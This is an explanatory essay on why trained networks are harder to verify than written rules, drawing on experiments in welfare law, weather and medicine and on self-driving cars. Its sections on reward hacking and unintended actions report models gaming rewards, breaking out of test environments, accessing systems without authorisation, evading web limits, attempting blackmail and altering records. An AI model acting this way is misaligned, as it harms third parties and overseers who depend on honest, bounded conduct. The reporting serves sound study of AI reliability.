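People built the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s to do jobs that specialists do by judgement, and at first the results were very good. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University, used around 500 if-then rules to choose antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 study, Victor Yu and colleagues gave ten meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and several less experienced people, including a medical student. Eight outside specialists, who did not know where each treatment came from, judged MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student.

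MYCIN never went into routine hospital use. A consultation meant typing in answers for about half an hour, and the hospital's records were not on a computer that MYCIN could read. It also had no knowledge beyond its rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the disease long before the treatment ended. MYCIN had no rule about replacing lost fluids and could not detect that one was missing.

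Ten cases of one disease could not reveal this kind of gap. Developers of expert systems could add a rule for each gap they found, but that became expensive. Specialists often could not say how they reached their conclusions, so engineers had to extract the rules through long interviews. The rules then needed constant revision, even in a commercial success such as R1, which by the mid-1980s configured 95 to 98% of Digital Equipment Corporation's orders correctly.

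Douglas Lenat thought the remedy was to write down common sense as well. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of statements about everyday life by hand. It found some commercial uses but did not give computers the broad understanding Lenat had hoped for. By the early 1990s, many companies had given up on expert systems. Simple rule-based programs continued to do well in jobs such as calculating tax or checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations, where somebody can list most of what matters in advance.

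### What explicit rules secure

After the second 737 MAX crash, engineers could locate the dangerous behaviour in MCAS and change it. Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle became too steep, and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators could examine each change before they let the aircraft fly again from late 2020, about 20 months after grounding it. Developers of a trained network can also correct bad behaviour, as OpenAI did with the goblins, but they cannot list the exact conditions they changed and work out from them what else will be affected.

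A sub-postmaster with Horizon's error logs would have had a much better chance in court, but critics of Robodebt understood the rule and still could not stop it for years. Readable rules also did not prevent the mistakes. In all three scandals, the harm came from people's decisions about what to build, what to believe and whether to admit an error, and an organisation can make the same decisions about a trained network.

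Proof gives the strongest assurance, but it is still rare. The proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while ordinary products contain millions. Better tools, and recently AI that writes proofs, should reduce this work. But they will not provide a specification for choosing a patient's treatment or summarising a report, which are the kinds of tasks people turned to trained networks to do. For these tasks, the realistic alternative to a network is a person or an expert system with undiscovered gaps.

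## Why does training not guarantee the intended behaviour?

The author of the three-rule benefit check settles what it will do for every household, including kinds of household that have never applied. Training settles this too, but nobody can read the result. The main argument against trusting trained systems fully starts from this difference:

1. Training searches for weights that score well, either on a set of examples or on a reward.
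2. Many different functions score equally well, and they can give different outputs for inputs that were not in the training data.
3. Nobody has a readable statement of which of these functions the training selected.
4. The score is only a proxy for what the developers wanted, so a function can score well while doing something else.
5. Therefore a good score does not guarantee that the system will behave as intended on new inputs.

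Training may still select exactly the right function, and a trained system may misbehave no more often than a rule-based program with the same job. But being sure that the function is right requires evidence beyond the score, such as tests of particular requirements, a proof, or an explanation of what the weights compute.

### Welfare cases with known rules

To find out whether a network has learned the right rules, a researcher has to know what the rules are. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, therefore invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

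- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man;
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
- be married to the patient;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them valid claims. Each case contained the 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three layers between input and output, and tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. The networks classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of these cases correctly.

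He then took claimants who met every other condition and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks approved people of almost any age. The third network's decisions depended somewhat on age, but its age limit was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. The distance condition had no effect on any of the networks' decisions.

The scores were high because most invalid claims failed several conditions at once, so a network could refuse them without knowing every condition. For each condition, the program made 200 claims that failed it and filled in the other facts at random. Suppose a network has learned four conditions and ignores the other two. It correctly refuses the 800 claims built to fail the four it knows. If each known condition has an even chance of failing in the remaining 400 claims, one in 16 of them passes all four. The network wrongly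 approves those 25 claims and gets the other 2,375 cases right, which is about 99%.

When Bench-Capon tested the networks on claims that failed only one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. He then trained new networks on such claims. The largest never learned the task properly, but the other two classified about 98% of these claims correctly and took some account of all the conditions, though they still treated women as old enough from about 45 and men from about 50. They scored 99.25% and 99.00% on the original test, almost the same as the first networks, so its results could not be used to distinguish the better networks from the worse ones. Bench-Capon knew which claims to test only because he had written the rules himself.

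Nearly thirty years later, *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment 50 times with modern software. The networks again scored about 99% on the ordinary test. They scored 50%, no better than guessing, on cases that depended only on distance. Training on 50,000 cases instead of 2,400 raised the ordinary score to 99.8%, but the distance score to only 64–67%. The simplest network scored 97% on distance after training on 50,000 cases in which every invalid claim failed exactly one condition.

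Rijsbosch's bachelor's thesis, *Responsible AI*, tested all six conditions separately and found that the networks had learned none of them perfectly. They scored only about 86% even on the simple yes-or-no conditions. The explanation that they learned four conditions and ignored two is therefore probably too simple. Rijsbosch also invented cases based on the real conditions for Dutch childcare benefit, and networks again scored well without learning the conditions properly.

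Real claims might teach a network more than these invented ones. Bench-Capon pointed out that people tend to apply only if they have some chance of qualifying, so real refusals may often depend on a single condition. He did not consider this certain, and an office that doesn't know the true conditions cannot check.

### Many functions with the same score

Steging and colleagues also used real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair the damage from a wrongful act. They reduced these to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks with one or two hidden layers learned to classify every case correctly when the training data included all 1,024. The argument about new inputs does not apply there, because there are none, but Steging and colleagues note that a simple lookup table would then be enough.

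They trained other networks on 500 cases, but some were repeats, so the training data covered only about 35% of the possible cases and left roughly 660 open. Since the answer to each open case could be yes or no, about 2⁶⁶⁰ different functions agree with all the training data, a number with around 200 digits. The networks still got at least 96% of all possible cases right, so training favoured functions close to the correct one. However, their answers depended little on whether the act could be imputed to the person, which is one of the law's conditions.

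D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are test examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training.

The one-neuron benefit network can show how this happens. Suppose we add an input that marks whether someone in the household has a senior bus pass, and that in the old files every household with an older member has a pass and no other household does. The pass marker and the older-member marker are then always equal, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount. The data can determine the sum of the two weights, but the difference between them keeps its initial value.

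Suppose training brings the sum of the age and pass weights to 3. If the age weight starts at 1 and the pass weight at −1, they end at 2.5 and 0.5. With the starting values swapped, they end at 0.5 and 2.5. Both networks output 0.82 for a household that has an older member and a pass, and whose other inputs contribute −1.5. If the grandmother in that household has never applied for a pass, the first network outputs 0.73 and approves the household, while the second outputs 0.27 and refuses it. Tests on the old files could not reveal this difference.

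D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained models in the same way except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights. The models did about equally well on held-out data, but in every field their results differed on stress tests, which used inputs designed to check a particular requirement.

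Misleading data cause a different problem. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that fits such data well will probably pick up the same fault, as with asthma in the pneumonia records, so developers can look for the cause in the data. In the bus-pass example, nothing in the files is wrong, but two networks from the same process treat the grandmother differently, and the developers may never learn which one they have.

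### Changing the names in a program

A language model's behaviour can also depend on details that nobody would think to put in a specification. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe software that finds surprising behaviour in language models, edits the prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes. In one case, they asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a short animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum, with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function takes a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by "max", rounds down and adds "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11.

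Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" mostly prevented it. Renaming the parameters doesn't change the numbers the function returns when a computer runs the script, because the names only mark where each value goes.

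Programmers usually choose names that describe what their code does, so relying on names probably helps a model predict text about code. Here the names were misleading, and a person in a hurry could have made the same mistake. The researchers' software also picked this case because it was odd, so 26 out of 30 doesn't measure how often Gemma misreads code in general, and stronger models may well get this script right. But the example shows that a model can answer one version of a question correctly and get another wrong, even when the two are equivalent for the task. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted", but the story remained a comedy when the prompt said "I love being accepted" instead.

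### Learning a different goal

Some trained systems act over many steps, for example by playing a game or writing and running code. Such a system can remain competent in a new situation but pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either behaviour.

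Goals are harder to identify in language models, but developers have seen habits spread in a similar way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had carried over from training tasks that did mention one. This may not be goal misgeneralisation in the full sense, since nobody showed that the model was aiming to please a reviewer.

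### Earning reward without doing the task

In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every training level, but in reward hacking the reward itself is faulty, and a system learns to score highly without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic recounts an early example from a boat-racing game that gave points for passing checkpoints. The system learned to circle the same checkpoints forever because this scored more than finishing the race.

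A language model that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests may likewise find a way to pass them without solving the problem. In the same run where Mythos Preview wrote to imaginary reviewers, it also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic later stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them, and flagged over 10% for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks, so faulty tasks stayed in use.

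To see how much harm training on tasks open to cheating could do, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Claude Opus models on 80 tasks that it knew had this flaw. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model had not behaved like this before the extra training, and publicly available Claude models did not go as far in the same simulations.

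This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause much worse behaviour, though the training was extreme and another language model simulated the results of every action. The model seemed normal in tests with no obvious grader, so ordinary checks could easily have missed the problem.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports some of the same effect outside a company's own training setup.

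### Written principles

AI companies write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution. Like OpenAI's instruction about goblins, such a document reads like a set of rules, but no inference engine applies it.

The principles influence a model mainly by shaping its training. In a method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and these judgements provide the reward for further training. This process turns the principle into many small changes to the weights. As with any training, many functions fit the examples, and the judgements are a proxy for the principle.

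Training text can affect a model's behaviour even when it gives no instructions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat but did not show how to cheat. The models then cheated more or less than before, depending on the documents. The researchers call the work preliminary. Anthropic believes that Claude's attempts at blackmail in earlier tests came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

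Developers have good reason to write principles and train models on them, but they still have to test how far a model will follow those principles. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had previously described the practice as unethical. A rule-based program with a working check would have blocked price-fixing every time, provided someone had managed to define it in code.

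### Unintended actions on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

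The company at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to continue and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the signs were unmistakable. Another model stopped by itself during the original incident but continued in most reruns.

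Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases from tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

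Later that month, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined tests in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed and affected real people and organisations.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as the original four, yet about a fifth of AISI's runs went wrong. The models in the security exercises also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to its public products. A low overall rate therefore gives little reassurance to someone who uses a model in conditions like those in which the failures occurred.

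The cause is also uncertain. Anthropic suspects that tasks on which the models could cheat contributed, but it found no single source in its training for the biased reasoning. It did find a gap in its pre-release testing, which had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution. The models had done well enough in the situations Anthropic tested, but those results did not establish how they would behave in this one.

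A conventional attack program connected to the internet by mistake could also damage real systems. But engineers could usually work out from its code which systems it would try to enter and what would make it stop.

### Are written rules any better determined?

Defenders of trained systems can reply that rules have the same weakness, because no one's rules fully capture what they want. Boeing's requirements for MCAS did not capture what Boeing wanted, and the benefit program refuses a family that has saved for a funeral. Legal theorists say a word has "open texture" when its meaning is clear in ordinary cases but uncertain in others. A "household" certainly includes a couple and their children, but may or may not include a lodger who eats with them. In *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, Bench-Capon and Visser call the problem pervasive and include rule-based systems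 among those that must deal with it.

This objection is right that people can fail to express what they want in rules, but they can at least see what they have expressed. A reviewer who reads the limit on savings can ask whether it should apply to money for a funeral. With the trained network, the reviewer has to think of a family with savings for a funeral, test that case, and then wonder whether the answer would change if the savings were slightly larger.

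The weights of a trained network determine its output for every input as completely as rules do. But people don't have a description of that input-output function that they can compare with what they want. A large expert system such as XCON can be nearly as hard to check, because its rules interact.

Readable rules are also not necessarily closer to what people want than what a network learns. A network trained on thousands of good summaries may capture what people want in a summary much better than any written definition, even though nobody can say exactly what the network has learned.

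### Do larger, better-trained models solve the problem?

The networks in the welfare experiments had fewer than 40 neurons, not counting inputs. Today's language models are far larger, and they handle many requests well that differ from anything in their training data. This success would be extremely unlikely if training picked arbitrarily among all the functions that fit the data.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could learn completely random labels for their training pictures, which does not help them classify new ones. The same networks did well on new pictures when trained on the true labels. They could have memorised those labels too, so something about the networks, the training procedure and the data must favour functions that generalise. This is a serious reason to expect trained systems to do well on new inputs, especially when they resemble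 the training data.

More varied data also help, because they rule out functions that would otherwise fit. If some older people in the benefit files had no bus pass, training could separate the two weights. Steging and colleagues obtained their best results with data that tested each condition separately. But they could create those data only because they knew the conditions, and developers of a general-purpose assistant cannot list every requirement.

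Recent models have improved on behaviour that developers know about. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious security incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that additional training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a test kept separate from that training.

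Making a model more capable does not fix a faulty reward, and may make it easier for the model to find the fault. Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Researchers writing on its alignment blog report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but Anthropic's later case studies describe agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human who was acting on their behalf.

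## Which kind has been more reliable where both have done the same job?

Written rules and trained networks have rarely done the same job, because people mostly train networks for jobs that written rules do badly. Weather forecasting comes closest to a fair comparison, since one forecasting centre now runs both kinds every day from the same starting data. In medicine, researchers have mostly compared networks with simpler models that also learn from data but people can read. In driving, researchers have usually compared networks with human drivers.

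### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, American researchers wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Each model predicted whether a patient would survive, using what doctors had found when the patient first arrived.

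A neural network was the most accurate model. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, according to a summary by Verma and Gill (2021). Logistic regression is the one-neuron model from the benefit example, with a readable weight for each fact about the patient.

A different program learned if-then rules from the patients' records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying. This pattern, described earlier, arose because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), who worked on the original study, adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. Since the pattern was in the data, the network had almost certainly learned it too.

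The researchers could probably have corrected the network's treatment of asthma. But they could not tell what similar patterns it contained, so they decided against using it on patients and used logistic regression instead.

Later work suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and others developed a more flexible readable model, a generalised additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve:

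*s* = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look at each curve separately, and some versions add a few terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer together. When Caruana's team fitted such a model to the pneumonia records, a history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of one of his talks, Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had learned these patterns too. Nobody knew at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about them, and the researchers had been lucky to find out about asthma.

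The new model was 86% accurate, about the same as the old network. Logistic regression reached about 84% in the newer tests, so part of the original gap probably came from how people had built the models.

A doctor can also edit the new model, for example by flattening the curve for asthma. Whoever edits it has to rely on medical knowledge, because hospitals rarely sent asthmatics home and the records don't show how they would have done there. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited version would still suit a health insurer.

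### When readable models are as accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks cases like this are common. In a widely cited 2019 article, she argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. She rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. When the data are a carefully prepared table of meaningful facts, such as age, income or previous convictions, she finds that simple methods often perform about as well as complicated ones.

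She argues on theoretical grounds that many different models usually fit such data almost equally well, as in the experiments on underspecification. If that set of good models is large, it probably includes a readable one, though finding it may take a lot of computing. Readable models also help people notice mistakes in the data, and correcting those can make the next version more accurate.

One of Rudin's examples concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to offend again. She and her colleagues had a program search for a short list of rules that predicted re-arrest in Florida. The resulting list predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. But both were right only about two thirds of the time, so the tie may mostly show that re-arrest is hard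 to predict from such records. It is weaker evidence about tasks where the data have a lot of complex structure.

Interpreting images, sound and free text is a task of that kind. A single pixel means nothing alone, so a rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, diagnose melanoma" would be useless. In a 2012 contest to name the main object in a photograph, a neural network missed the right answer with all five of its guesses 15% of the time. The runner-up, which relied on image features designed by people, missed it 26% of the time. Within three years, the best networks had an error rate below 4%.

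Rudin's group has since built image networks that are partly readable. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the wing pattern, with parts of training pictures, and displays the matches. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. But training still determines which parts the network treats as similar, and nobody can work that out by reading the weights.

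Welfare eligibility depends on facts that fit in a table, so Rudin's argument applies to it quite directly. An office that wants to train a model on its past decisions should at least try a readable one before it accepts a neural network. The argument is much less useful to anyone who needs software to read an X-ray or summarise a report.

### Weather forecasts from equations and from data

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how temperature, pressure and wind in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this calculation until it has a forecast for next week. People wrote the equations, along with approximations for things too small for the boxes, such as individual clouds. Many meteorologists consider the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of ECMWF, a European forecasting centre, the best model of this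 type.

Networks instead learn from decades of past weather. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines old observations with a physics model. The network learns to predict the weather several hours ahead from the weather at one moment, and it can then use its own output as the next input.

ECMWF began running such a network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS in February 2025. That July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble produced forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy.

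The network is also better on average. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller for forecasts several days ahead. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much more accurately but is generally worse at predicting their strength, because it makes them too weak. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km instead of 9 km, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that it forecasts temperatures high in the atmosphere less accurately.

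AIFS still needs the physics-based system to turn millions of observations into a complete picture of the current weather, which is the starting point for its forecast. ECMWF prepared an upgrade that changed how the IFS produced that picture. With the new starting data, the first version of AIFS made errors in surface temperature that were up to 20% larger, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Its weights had been fitted to data with slightly different statistical properties. ECMWF found the problem by testing AIFS with the new data before the upgrade, so its users never had to rely on the worse forecasts. It trained the next version on samples of the new data, which removed the problem except for a small effect in the Arctic. Both upgrades went live on 12 May 2026, according to ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026).

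### Record-breaking weather

Average errors mostly reflect ordinary days. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, preprint 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested the networks on weather outside the range of their training data. They looked for places where the temperature or wind speed in 2018 or 2020 broke the local record for that month since 1979. For 2020, they found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many records because each grid square counts separately.

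Zhang and colleagues compared three networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from the IFS. Over all days in 2020, the networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast range, especially in the first few days. The networks predicted too few records, and the further the weather went past the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks had a structural problem with extrapolation. They did not test AIFS.

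Several groups have since disputed that conclusion. One objection is that a network trained to minimise its squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given today's weather, Thursday's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38 or 40°C, and that the record is 39°C. The network will forecast 37°C, which is the best single number to give, but if 40°C occurs, the forecast will be 3 degrees too low. Someone who examines only the days on which records fell will find that even an ideal forecast of this kind is always too low, and that the shortfall grows with the size of the record.

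This accounts for much of the apparent ceiling in the networks' forecasts. It does not fully explain why HRES did better, because a physics model that forecast one of the four temperatures at random would also average 37°C on the days when 40°C occurred.

Part of the answer may lie in the data used as the truth. Measurements don't cover every grid square, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction such as ERA5 or with the IFS's own estimate of current conditions. Zhang and colleagues mainly judged the networks against ERA5 and HRES against the IFS estimate, which is common practice. They also tested versions of two networks against the IFS estimate, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison on a coarser grid. For temperature records, the three networks had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 served as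 the truth, but larger errors when the IFS estimate did. For wind records, HRES predicted the strength better in both cases.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used one statistical method to convert each single-number forecast from the same three networks and HRES into a range of probabilities. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi were usually more informative than HRES about extremes, including records. They fitted the adjustment to the same year they used to judge the forecasts, so the results show what information the forecasts contained, but a forecaster might not be able to extract all of it in advance.

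### Ensembles on record heat

Ensembles avoid the problem with averages because the share of forecasts that exceed a record gives the probability of breaking it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble for 2022. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. A 30% forecast therefore scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it does not, so the score penalises both missed records and false alarms.

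For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction to the IFS lowered its percentage to about the same level as WeatherNext 2's, but its Brier score was still worse.

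Those results used the IFS estimate as the truth. When the forecasts were compared with ERA5 instead, the networks' advantage mostly disappeared, and the IFS did better at some times of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The networks did better again, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's score for records was 10% better than the IFS's at three days and 19% better at three and a half. About half of the station records still exceeded every forecast in each AI ensemble, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS.

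Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year, scoring them against ERA5, and all four beat the IFS on heat and cold records. Results for wind were mixed, and one small network was clearly worse. Two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records came from cases where no record was broken, because it gave fewer false alarms. When a record was broken, its forecasts were about 3% worse than those of the IFS. Fewer false alarms are valuable, since people stop listening to warnings that prove wrong, but people preparing a city for a deadly heatwave care more about the forecasts for records that do occur. The other three networks beat the IFS in both kinds of case.

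These studies cast serious doubt on the claim that networks cannot forecast beyond the records in their training data. The studies cover a single year, and the physics model has improved since then. Physics-based forecasts of record wind may well still be better in some respects.

Hurricane forecasts are another reason to be cautious about general claims. AIFS underestimates the strength of tropical cyclones, but in 2025 a Google DeepMind model beat even the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of hurricane intensity at most ranges, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It also predicted the paths of that season's Atlantic hurricanes better than any other model. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the model was again ahead on hurricane paths in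 both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

### Tesla and Waymo

For years, Tesla used networks to recognise lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, while hand-written code decided how to drive. In early 2024, it released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to the release notes, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code for driving on city streets.

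A good test of written rules against training would be to compare crashes before and after Tesla switched from one to the other, in the same cars on the same roads, but Tesla has not published the figures needed. In late 2025, it reported about one major collision for every 5 million miles driven with the supervised version of the software, compared with about one every 700,000 miles for American drivers overall. But the supervised version requires a human to watch the road and take over if necessary, so the figure reflects the combined performance of the driver and the network. The comparison is also uneven because Tesla's cars are newer than average and their owners choose when to turn the software on.

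Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, uses lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps. Neural networks interpret the sensor data, predict what other people will do and propose a path, and a separate layer of software checks the path. The cars can also request advice from remote staff. Nobody sits behind the wheel, so Waymo's crash record does not depend on a supervising driver.

Waymo publishes that record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of average drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

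| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |

The top row means that Waymo had about three such crashes where average drivers would have had about 58.

An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles through 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

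The institute's researchers had to judge from short descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. They note that Waymo's expensive sensors make minor damage more likely to count as reportable, which would make its cars look worse. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers where they operate, but much weaker evidence that training is the reason. The comparison group includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a program made entirely of written rules would avoid those problems too. Waymo's extra sensors, maps, path checks and remote staff may also prevent crashes. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. To measure what training contributes, researchers would need a driverless car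 with the same equipment but hand-written driving code, and no company runs a comparable service with one.

### Unusual situations

People often summarize such evidence by saying that trained systems do better on average but worse in rare cases. The pneumonia network, AIFS's underestimates of cyclone strength and some of Waymo's failures fit this description. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. That December, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road.

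Waymo's problems during the blackout are harder to blame on training because they came at least partly from a precaution that people had designed. Waymo explained that its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that the staff received too many requests at once.

Other evidence contradicts the summary. Record heat is rare, and the AI ensembles forecast it better overall than the physics model did in most of the 2026 tests. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest for serious crashes, which are also rare.

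Rare outcomes can arise in common situations. Most serious crashes begin in ordinary places, such as intersections, where Waymo's networks have had a great deal of practice. By Waymo's figures, average drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its own cars had 15. Similarly, Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record temperature in one place may resemble weather the network has seen somewhere else. A school bus with its stop sign out may be much less familiar to a network, even though it is easy to describe in a written rule.

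More examples would probably help with school buses, and training on probabilities instead of averages seems to have helped with record heat. Neither change would have corrected the pneumonia network's predictions for asthmatics, because further records from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern.

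## What can be proved about a trained network?

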